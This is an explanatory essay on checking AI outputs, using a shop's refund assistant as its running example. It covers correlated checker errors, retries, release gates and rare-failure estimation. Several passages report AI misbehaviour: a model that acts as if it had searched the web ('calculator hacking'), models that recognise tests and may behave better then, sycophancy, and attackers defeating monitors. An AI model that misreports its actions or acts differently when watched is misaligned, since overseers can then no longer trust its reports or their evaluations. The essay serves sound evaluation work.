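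The reviewers could compare the answers only with a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was real. Gurram's study relied on a single adjudicator for the disputed cases, which is a reason for some caution. But the explanation is convincing, because a person with the wrong information faces the same trade-off curve as a machine. A reviewer at the shop who sees only the customer's message can't tell whether the order record supports the refund.

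Gurram tested 17 combinations of language model and prompt as judges of the same 100 runs. Agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording the prompt for a single model could shift its agreement by up to 0.39, so a miss rate measured with one prompt may not apply after someone rewrites it.

### Do two checkers add up?

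Adding a second checker helps only if it catches wrong decisions that the first misses. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of wrong decisions, and the shop adds a second with the same error rates and releases only decisions that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of wrong decisions. If they make the same mistakes, they still miss 10%.

False blocks accumulate, because either checker can stop a right decision. With 5% each, the joint false-block rate is between 5% and 10%:

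| Overlap between the checkers' mistakes | Wrong decisions released, out of 400 | Right decisions blocked, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | 480 |
| What independence would give | 4 | 936 |
| None | 0 | 960 |

The overlap can also differ between the two kinds of mistake. In the worst case, both checkers miss the same 40 wrong decisions but block different right ones. The shop would then release as many wrong decisions as with one checker and block twice as many right ones.

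Two checkers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Suppose 32 of the 400 wrong decisions depend on facts that are not in the order record, such as whether a vase was already cracked. Two checkers that read only the record will miss all 32. Suppose each also misses 8 of the other 368 at random. Each checker then has a miss rate of 10%, but together they release about 32 wrong decisions instead of the 4 expected if their misses were independent.

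### Independently written programs

Engineers faced this question long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Ideally, the versions fail independently, so a majority rarely fails at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, working without talking to each other, write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In their conclusion, quoted on technology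 writer Jack Ganssle's blog, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level but limited the finding to "the particular problem" in their experiment.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

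Using different tools and languages did not remove the problem. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is very large, although a much smaller one would cover them.

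Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of this gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

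### Shared mistakes among language models

The same thing happens when language models act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes were independent.

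Kohli converts this overlap into a number of "effective" votes. Let k be the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

- effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For these nine judges φ was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

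The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On a second set of sentence pairs, the majority did worse than the best judge (77.7% against 84.2%) because weaker judges that made similar mistakes outvoted it. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and an independent one.

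The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, so people seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the annotators' majority defined the right answer. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree on, so the shop shouldn't expect nine judges to do this badly on clear cases.

Other measurements point the same way:

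- *Legal questions.* In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *Forecasts.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas a typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
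- *Unrelated models.* *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a model from Google and one from the company Writer with no publicly known connection. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time.

Many of the models in these studies are no longer current, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

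A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops. By Kohli's formula, they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any of its members. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within the same family of models and 0.34 across different families. A shop adding a second checker would therefore probably gain more from a different model than from a new prompt for the same model. Our earlier example suggests it might gain even more from a checker with different information, such as a person who inspects the returned vase.

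### Limits that do not assume independence

A company can calculate a safe limit without knowing how its checkers' mistakes overlap. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose actions depend on several uncertain judgements.

In one of their examples, an agent tries to send information to an outside service, and a classifier estimates the chance that each of two earlier messages contains company secrets. The estimates are 45% and 25%. A rule that checks each message separately and blocks only above 50% would allow the action. But the chance that at least one message contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% otherwise. A monitor that compares this worst case with the 50% limit blocks the action.

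Because the monitor always calculates for the worst overlap, it will sometimes block actions that are safe enough. Its limit also depends on how accurate the estimates that go into it are. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on examples with known answers and using the upper end of a confidence interval for its failure rate. They assume that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often, and leave others to check this. The phrase about administrator approval in Ray's experiment shows how easily that assumption can fail for a language model.

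The shop could also measure the overlap directly by running both checkers on the same wrong decisions. If 300 randomly chosen wrong decisions include none that both checkers miss, the joint miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 4%, reviewers would have to examine about 7,500 decisions to find those 300, which is a lot of work but possible.

It isn't feasible to measure much lower rates directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software reliable enough for life-critical use, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the other arguments for this assumption too weak to accept it as an axiom. To show that its two checkers jointly miss fewer than one wrong decision in a million, even the shop would need about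 3 million wrong decisions without a joint miss, which would take 20 years at 400 a day.

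## Can a detected error be turned into a correct output?

After the shop's checker blocks 840 decisions in a day, 840 customers are still waiting. The shop can refuse to decide, pass the request to a member of staff, run the assistant again, ask it to revise its decision, or switch to a simpler program. These options differ mainly in where a right decision would come from:

| After a block | Possible source of a right decision |
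|---|---|
| Refuse | None |
| Refer to a person | The person's judgement, and any evidence they collect |
| Retry | The same model, if it sometimes gets this request right |
| Revise | The same model, plus any feedback it receives |
| Switch | A different program that gets this request right |

### Refusing and referring

A refusal is most useful when somebody learns about it. Saltzer and Kaashoek distinguish fail-fast components, which report an error, from fail-stop components, which just stop. When a component stops without reporting an error, other parts of the system need something like a timer to notice, and they may mistake the stopped component for a slow one. A customer who hears nothing about her refund is in the same position, so the shop should at least tell her that it hasn't made a decision.

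If staff get 90% of the 840 requests right, rather than all of them as assumed earlier, 9,876 customers receive the right decision instead of 9,960. At five minutes per request, handling the requests takes 70 hours a day, which is work for about nine full-time employees. Staff are more likely to be right if they can find out something the assistant didn't know, for instance by phoning the courier.

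### Retrying

Running the assistant again is much cheaper. Saltzer and Kaashoek explain that a retry can usually overcome a transient fault, such as a voltage surge, but not a persistent one, such as a memory bit stuck at zero. A language model can make both kinds of mistake. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may misread an order number once and read it correctly the next time. But it may also misunderstand a clause of the refund policy the same way on every attempt.

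Suppose first that every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of being right. As before, m is the checker's miss rate and b its false-block rate. An attempt can end in an accepted right answer, with probability p(1 − b), or an accepted wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)m. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the next attempt starts from the same position. Therefore:

- chance that the first accepted answer is right = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)m)

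The number of retries does not appear in this formula. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of it for agents that work through a chain of steps. With the shop's figures (p = 96%, b = 5%, m = 10%), an accepted answer is right 99.56% of the time, the same as without retries, but almost every customer now gets an answer. About 9,956 decisions are right and 44 wrong, compared with 9,120 right and 40 wrong when the shop blocks 840 decisions and does not retry them.

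The result is much worse when right answers are rare. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), 1% of proposed conclusions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Only 47.6% of the accepted conclusions are right. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (m = 0), every accepted answer is right. Retrying is therefore safe with a proof checker such as Lean, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

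### Requests the model always gets wrong

It is seldom realistic to assume that every request has the same chance of success. When Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied too much within a chain for a single rate to fit the data.

Consider the opposite extreme, in which the assistant always gets the same 9,600 requests right and the other 400 wrong. Suppose the checker still makes its mistakes independently on each attempt. On a request that the assistant always gets wrong, the checker releases a wrong decision with probability 10% after one try, 41% within five and 65% within ten. For k tries, the probability is 1 − 0.9^k. Over a whole day, the shop gets these results:

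| Tries allowed | Right decisions released | Wrong decisions released | Requests without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,120 | 40 | 840 |
| 2 | 9,576 | 76 | 348 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 164 | 236 |
| 10 | 9,600 | 261 | 139 |

Retrying has sent customers errors that the checker had caught. All the extra right decisions come from requests that the assistant had got right the first time and the checker had blocked by mistake. With unlimited retries, the shop would release all 400 wrong decisions, and its error rate would be 4%, the same as with no checker.

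A second try may still be worthwhile because it adds 456 right decisions and only 36 wrong ones, while a third adds about 23 right and 32 wrong. The shop could allow two tries and send the remaining 348 requests to staff, who would have less than half as much work as before.

The checker's mistakes may not be independent either. If the assistant repeats a wrong decision in the same words, a checker with no randomness will return the same verdict every time. Retrying then releases no additional errors, but it also doesn't release any right decisions that the checker blocked.

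The shop could check each answer more than once instead of asking for more answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes independent checks of one answer, which make the verdict more reliable, from drawing new answers, which is only a search. With two independent checks that together miss 1% of wrong decisions, five tries release about 20 of the 400 wrong decisions instead of 164. Checks that tend to miss the same errors would help less.

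### Evidence from programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early warning about retries with imperfect checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its answer passed a test. Stroebl and colleagues had models write short programs, used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that had passed.

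Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. For some models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could bring those models up to that accuracy.

Later tries were also riskier than earlier ones. Models solved the easy tasks quickly, so the tasks that remained were mostly hard ones, on which a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They class 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per try, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

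| Try | Hard tasks, as a share of those still unsolved | Wrong programs, as a share of those accepted on this try |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

By the third try, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. The best number of tries therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing cost nothing. If errors were very harmful, the best number was zero. The risk rose steeply with more tries for some models and only gradually for others, and they could not explain why.

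The argument doesn't depend on a particular model, though these models are now old and stronger ones leave fewer hard tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a similar result for any mix of tasks. The success rate is lower than with a checker that accepts as many right answers and no wrong ones, by at most the number of tries multiplied by the average miss rate. With three tries and a 1% miss rate, the difference is at most 3 percentage points, but the limit is of little use for 100 tries.

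A retry also does not correct wrong answers that the checker accepts the first time. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) tested two small models on 72 programming tasks each. One of them, Ornith, gave 35 wrong first answers. The tests available to the system rejected 18 of these but accepted the other 17, which only a final set of tests exposed. Even a perfect repair method could have corrected only the 18 rejected answers.

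Exact checks make retries far more effective. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. Without checks, it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. In another test, a program checked the result after every four calculations and sent the model back to the last confirmed result if it found a mistake. One of 100 chains failed, and a chain took the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. However, the checking program had a shortcut for computing the result of four calculations, so it could have done the work without the model.

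### Revising an answer

A model that revises its answer starts from the rejected version instead of starting afresh. Revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also damage a right one that the checker rejected by mistake. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when the trade is worthwhile. Let R be the share of rejected wrong answers that a second attempt repairs, and D the share of rejected right answers that it damages. Replacing every rejected answer increases the number of right answers only if:

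- share of rejected answers that were wrong > D / (R + D)

At the shop, 360 of the 840 blocked decisions were wrong, or 43%. Releasing revised versions of all 840 without rechecking them would result in fewer errors than releasing the originals only if D, the share of right decisions damaged, were less than three-quarters of R, the share of wrong decisions repaired. If the assistant repaired half of the wrong decisions, for example, it would reduce errors only if it damaged fewer than 37.5% of the right ones.

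Hegde measured how often retrying corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, using LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on school mathematics problems. A detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong. The model then retried the flagged problems with worked examples chosen for the kind of mistake the detector suspected. It corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong (74.6%), a net gain of eight correct answers. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66.

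One reason was that 67.1% of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing to correct in them. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats three. The model correctly multiplied 16 by 3, but the problem required subtraction.

Hegde summarises earlier studies which found that asking a model to criticise and revise its answer without outside information made its results on such problems worse. A current model would probably correct more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones, so the shop should measure both rates on its own assistant. But a model that misunderstands the refund policy has no obvious way to discover this by rereading its decision. A failed test, a message from the payment system or a corrected order record could give it the missing information.

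### Guidance from successful runs

Some runtime checks supply this kind of information while an agent is still working. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents software of the same name that is meant to help agents finish more tasks. The software uses a language model to extract the steps and their order from a skill, which is a written procedure for a type of task. It then uses the model to draw advice, warnings and signs of trouble from earlier successful and failed runs.

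When the agent reaches a step, SkillSentry supplies the advice for it. If the agent tries to skip ahead, SkillSentry blocks the action and identifies the missing step. It also prevents the agent from finishing until every required step is complete. In one example, an agent analysing economic data was about to adjust for inflation before putting quarterly and annual figures on the same basis. SkillSentry blocked the adjustment, and the agent went back and completed the missing step.

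Lu and colleagues tested SkillSentry with two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, and two models for each. Across 15 skills, average task success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and the agents needed only 7.8% more turns.

The right answers came partly from the agents themselves. Lu and colleagues kept only skills that every combination of agent and model had carried out successfully at least once in five trial runs, so the experiment does not show that SkillSentry helps with tasks an agent always fails. The rest came from the written procedures and from earlier runs that a separate program had marked as successful. When they put SkillSentry's guidance into the agent's instructions at the start, success still reached about 73.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on what the guidance contains, and less on when it is delivered.

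The test tasks were also closely related to those SkillSentry had learned from. For each skill, it learned from five versions of a task and was tested on three others, each in ten wordings. An agent with a completely new task, or with a faulty written procedure, might gain much less.

SkillSentry doesn't enforce its warnings strictly. If the agent repeats an action that resembles an earlier failure, SkillSentry allows it the second time, because the action may be right for the current task. If one of its checks crashes, the agent's action also goes ahead. This is reasonable for software meant to help an agent finish its task, but it would be a poor way to enforce the refund cap.

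### Switching to another program

In the 1970s, Brian Randell and colleagues developed recovery blocks, which retry a failed computation with a different program. The computer saves its current state, runs the main program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and runs an alternative program, whose result must pass the same test. If every alternative fails, the computer reports an error.

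A separately written alternative may be right where the main program is always wrong, although the two can share mistakes. The acceptance test can still let wrong results through, as it can with ordinary retries. Restoring the saved state undoes only effects that the computer can reverse, such as a draft decision, and not a refund that the shop has already paid.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is designed for machines whose movements can't be undone. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly can take over. A third component monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

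Suppose a robot arm in the shop's warehouse moves at up to 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs half a metre to stop from full speed. If the software checks the arm's position ten times a second, the arm can move another 20 centimetres before the next check, so the software must switch to braking whenever the arm comes within 70 centimetres of a shelf. As long as the brakes and sensors work as specified, the arm never hits a shelf, whatever the complex controller does. However, stopping the arm safely does not complete its task of picking up the vase.

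The simple controller can do less than the complex one because stopping is always acceptable when the alternative is a collision. Refund decisions have no comparable default. A simple program could approve refunds for unopened goods returned within 30 days, but it could not judge whether a vase had been cracked before it arrived. If a simple program could decide such claims correctly, the shop would not need the assistant for them.

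### Programs that correct themselves

For some mathematical functions, a faulty program can supply the information needed to correct its own mistakes. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how around 1990, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method.

Suppose a program computes the remainder when a number is divided by 7, but gives the wrong answer for 100. The corrector splits 100 at random into two numbers, say 37 and 63, and runs the program on each to get their remainders, 2 and 0. These add up to 2, the right remainder for 100. The corrector repeats this with new random splits and returns the most common result.

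The arithmetic wraps around at a large multiple of 7, so each of the two numbers is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of that range, at most two-fifths of the splits lead to a wrong answer on either number, so at least three-fifths give the right remainder. With 101 splits, the majority is right about 98% of the time even in the worst case, and more splits make an error as unlikely as the user wants.

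The program must be right on most inputs, and a tester can check this without a list of right answers. The tester picks two random numbers and compares the program's answer for their sum with the sum of its answers for each number. A program that always answered 0 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to a number raises the remainder by 1, or returns it to 0 if it was 6.

The same approach works for multiplying whole numbers, certain matrices and polynomials, and for several other functions. Each function needs a simple formula that computes the answer for any input from the answers for randomly chosen inputs. To multiply two whole numbers, the corrector splits both numbers and adds up four products, with small adjustments. This works as long as the program is wrong on at most one-sixteenth of inputs.

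A multiplication program that was wrong on 4% of random inputs would therefore be accurate enough for its errors to be corrected. The refund assistant is also wrong on 4% of requests, but its errors can't be corrected this way, because no formula derives the right decision about one cracked vase from decisions about other, randomly chosen requests.

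## What does passing a release gate show?

Inspection and retries deal with one decision at a time. When the supplier of the refund assistant offers a new version, the shop has to judge in advance how that version will decide thousands of requests. The shop can test it on old requests and refuse to install it if the results are poor. What the shop learns depends on how many requests it tries, how it chose them, and what it does with a bad result.

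### The parts of a gate

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of its models at the time:

| Part of the gate | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran the model on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness |
| Expert spot checks | Had experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaved as intended |
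| Safety evaluations | Tested whether the model helps malicious users and how it answers questions about subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, also tested for severe risks such as bioweapons and had people attack the model ("red teaming") |
| Small A/B tests | Gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage |

Some of these checks could block a release, while others only informed the decision. The blocking checks were safety evaluations, mostly about harm a malicious user could do. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. The experts' impressions did not block a release either. In April 2025 some testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days.

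OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements. In September 2026 it reported another blocking check for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, which evaluates the model's alignment before OpenAI's own staff use it.

A model can do badly on a check that only informs the release decision and still pass the gate. An outsider who learns that a model passed can therefore conclude something definite only about the checks that could have blocked the release, and only if the developer says which results would have done so.

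### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the shop will block any version that reveals one customer's address to another. It tries the new version on 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no leak. If the assistant leaked an address on 1% of requests, it would get through all 300 without a leak about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%.

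For n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Leaks that the limit still allows, at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | One every 10 days |

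*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how much evidence it takes to limit the risk from AI agents, calls such limits classical and cites work from 1934 and 1983. Their strength is still easy to overestimate. If the shop had initially considered every leak rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, 300 clean trials would still leave about an even chance of at least one leak in the next 300 requests.

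If the test finds one leak, the shop needs about 475 trials in total, with no second leak, to support the same 1% limit. It can't discard the failed test and run another 300 trials, because repeated attempts can produce a clean batch by chance. An assistant that leaks on exactly 1% of requests has about an even chance of producing at least one clean batch in 14 attempts. A version can also pass by chance when a developer puts many candidates through one test and releases the first that passes.

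The trials must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request about one vase may provide hardly more information than a single trial.

### This version, this configuration, inputs like those tested

The shop can say with 95% confidence that this version, in this configuration, leaks an address on fewer than 1% of requests like those it tested. This assumes that the shop would have noticed every leak. If its reviewers catch only 44% of errors, as the experts who assessed teaching videos did, 300 trials with no detected leaks support a limit of about 2.3% instead of 1%.

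The configuration includes the assistant's instructions, its tools and the computers it runs on. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same language model can respond differently on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request with a different group of requests. Small rounding errors accumulate and can cause these differences even at the setting meant to make the model's answers repeatable.

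In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make both the inputs and the configuration of a test resemble real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They then cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the count on its real conversations.

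The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that previously caused trouble, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For disallowed content alone, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%. But for one model, GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

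The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

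A model can also sometimes tell an ordinary test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more of the same tests will not correct the result. The simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones, which is perhaps the best argument for using them.

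### Is the new version worse?

The shop may also want to know whether the new version is worse than the current one. Suppose it keeps a set of difficult requests on which the current version is right 80% of the time, and it wants to detect a fall to 77%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and it wants at least an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% "power").

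Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula. With these error rates it becomes:

- requests needed = 7.85 × V / d²

Here d is the size of the fall, 0.03, and V measures how much the difference between the versions varies from request to request. If each version answers its own random set of requests, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337, and the shop needs about 2,900 requests per version.

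If both versions answer the same requests, neither can look better by happening to get easier ones, and only the requests on which they differ contribute to the variation. If 6% go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, V is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or about 0.089, and about 780 requests are enough.

Kotawala examined 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models and found that testing both models on the same questions typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Eleven of the comparisons still had too few questions for the difference they showed. The required number is also easy to miscalculate. In one example it was 1,028, but three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala tried gave 515 when used with a plausible shortcut.

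Once the shop has its results, it should compare them request by request. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Kübler and colleagues recommend a test that ignores the 910 requests on which the versions agree and considers only the 60 that became wrong and the 30 that became right. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 90 tosses only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the fall is almost certainly real. If the shop instead compared only the totals, as if they came from separate samples, it would conclude that a fall this large happens by chance about one time in 20.

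This test detected an accuracy drop of only 0.79 percentage points in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that stores some of its numbers less precisely to save computing power. The drop was small, but the probability of a result that extreme by chance was below 1 in 50,000.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the new version is just as good. With 300 shared requests, the shop would miss a 3-point fall nearly 60% of the time. A gate that blocks only significant falls therefore becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller. The shop can avoid this by requiring evidence that the new version is at most 3 points worse. If the versions are equally good but differ on 9% of requests, getting that evidence also takes roughly 780 requests.

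### Newly wrong answers behind a steady average

In the table, 60 decisions became wrong, but the average fell by only 3 points because 30 others became right. If 60 others had become right, the average would have stayed at 80%, and a gate that checked only the average would have passed the new version. Most of the 60 newly wrong decisions might still concern damaged goods, and those customers would be worse off.

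Changes like this also occur in real models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two models, Llama and Qwen, 2,000 exam-style questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. More than half the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change. Of the rest, the model improved on 34% and got worse on 28%. The typical change in the chance of a right answer was about 50 percentage points. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law.

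The shop could read every newly wrong decision before it installs a version, but some will be wrong only by chance. When Cacioli asked each question once instead of ten times, the comparison missed 42% of the questions that had really changed and flagged 25% of those that had not. It would be sensible to rerun each newly wrong request several times before anyone investigates it.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they cost money and don't show whether the average has fallen. That is good advice for measuring an average, but a shop that removed all the easy requests from its gate would get no warning if a new version started getting them wrong.

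### Twenty tests at once

A gate usually contains many tests, and each can raise a false alarm. If a new version is just as good as the current one, 20 independent tests at the 5% level will all pass with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At least one test will raise a false alarm the other 64% of the time, so a team that blocks a release on any alarm will reject most such versions.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, giving each a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related. But to detect the fall from 80% to 77% as reliably as before, each test needs about 1,480 shared requests instead of 780. If the shop stays at 780, it will detect the fall about 41% of the time.

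Related questions within a test provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine differences between neighbours in the ranking were too small for the benchmark to resolve. That number rose to six after the analysis accounted for models' tendency to get questions on the same subject right or wrong together.

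These drawbacks are a fair reason to let some checks inform a decision without blocking it. A person can look into an alarm, repeat the test and decide whether the drop matters. The risk is that the people who investigate also want to release the model.

### Failure rates too low to test

The 3/n rule requires an impractical amount of testing when failures must be extremely rare. For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers aim for fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

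In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. A system that fails once in a billion hours and one that fails once in 10 million hours will both almost certainly run for a year without failing, so a year of testing can't distinguish them, even with more efficient statistics.

A language model can answer a request much faster than an aircraft can complete a flight, so a developer could perhaps run 300,000 trials. But a person or an automated checker still has to judge all 300,000 outputs, and even a checker with a false-block rate of 0.1% would flag about 300 that contain no failure.

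Very low failure rates also matter when a system has many users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. A developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure to show directly that the chance is no higher than that.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

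Recent research tries to get more information from each trial. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually produces a safe answer may produce a harmful one once in a million attempts. In most of the experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it. They could therefore rank the queries by risk even when none had produced that answer.

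They found that the highest risk grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the harmful answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

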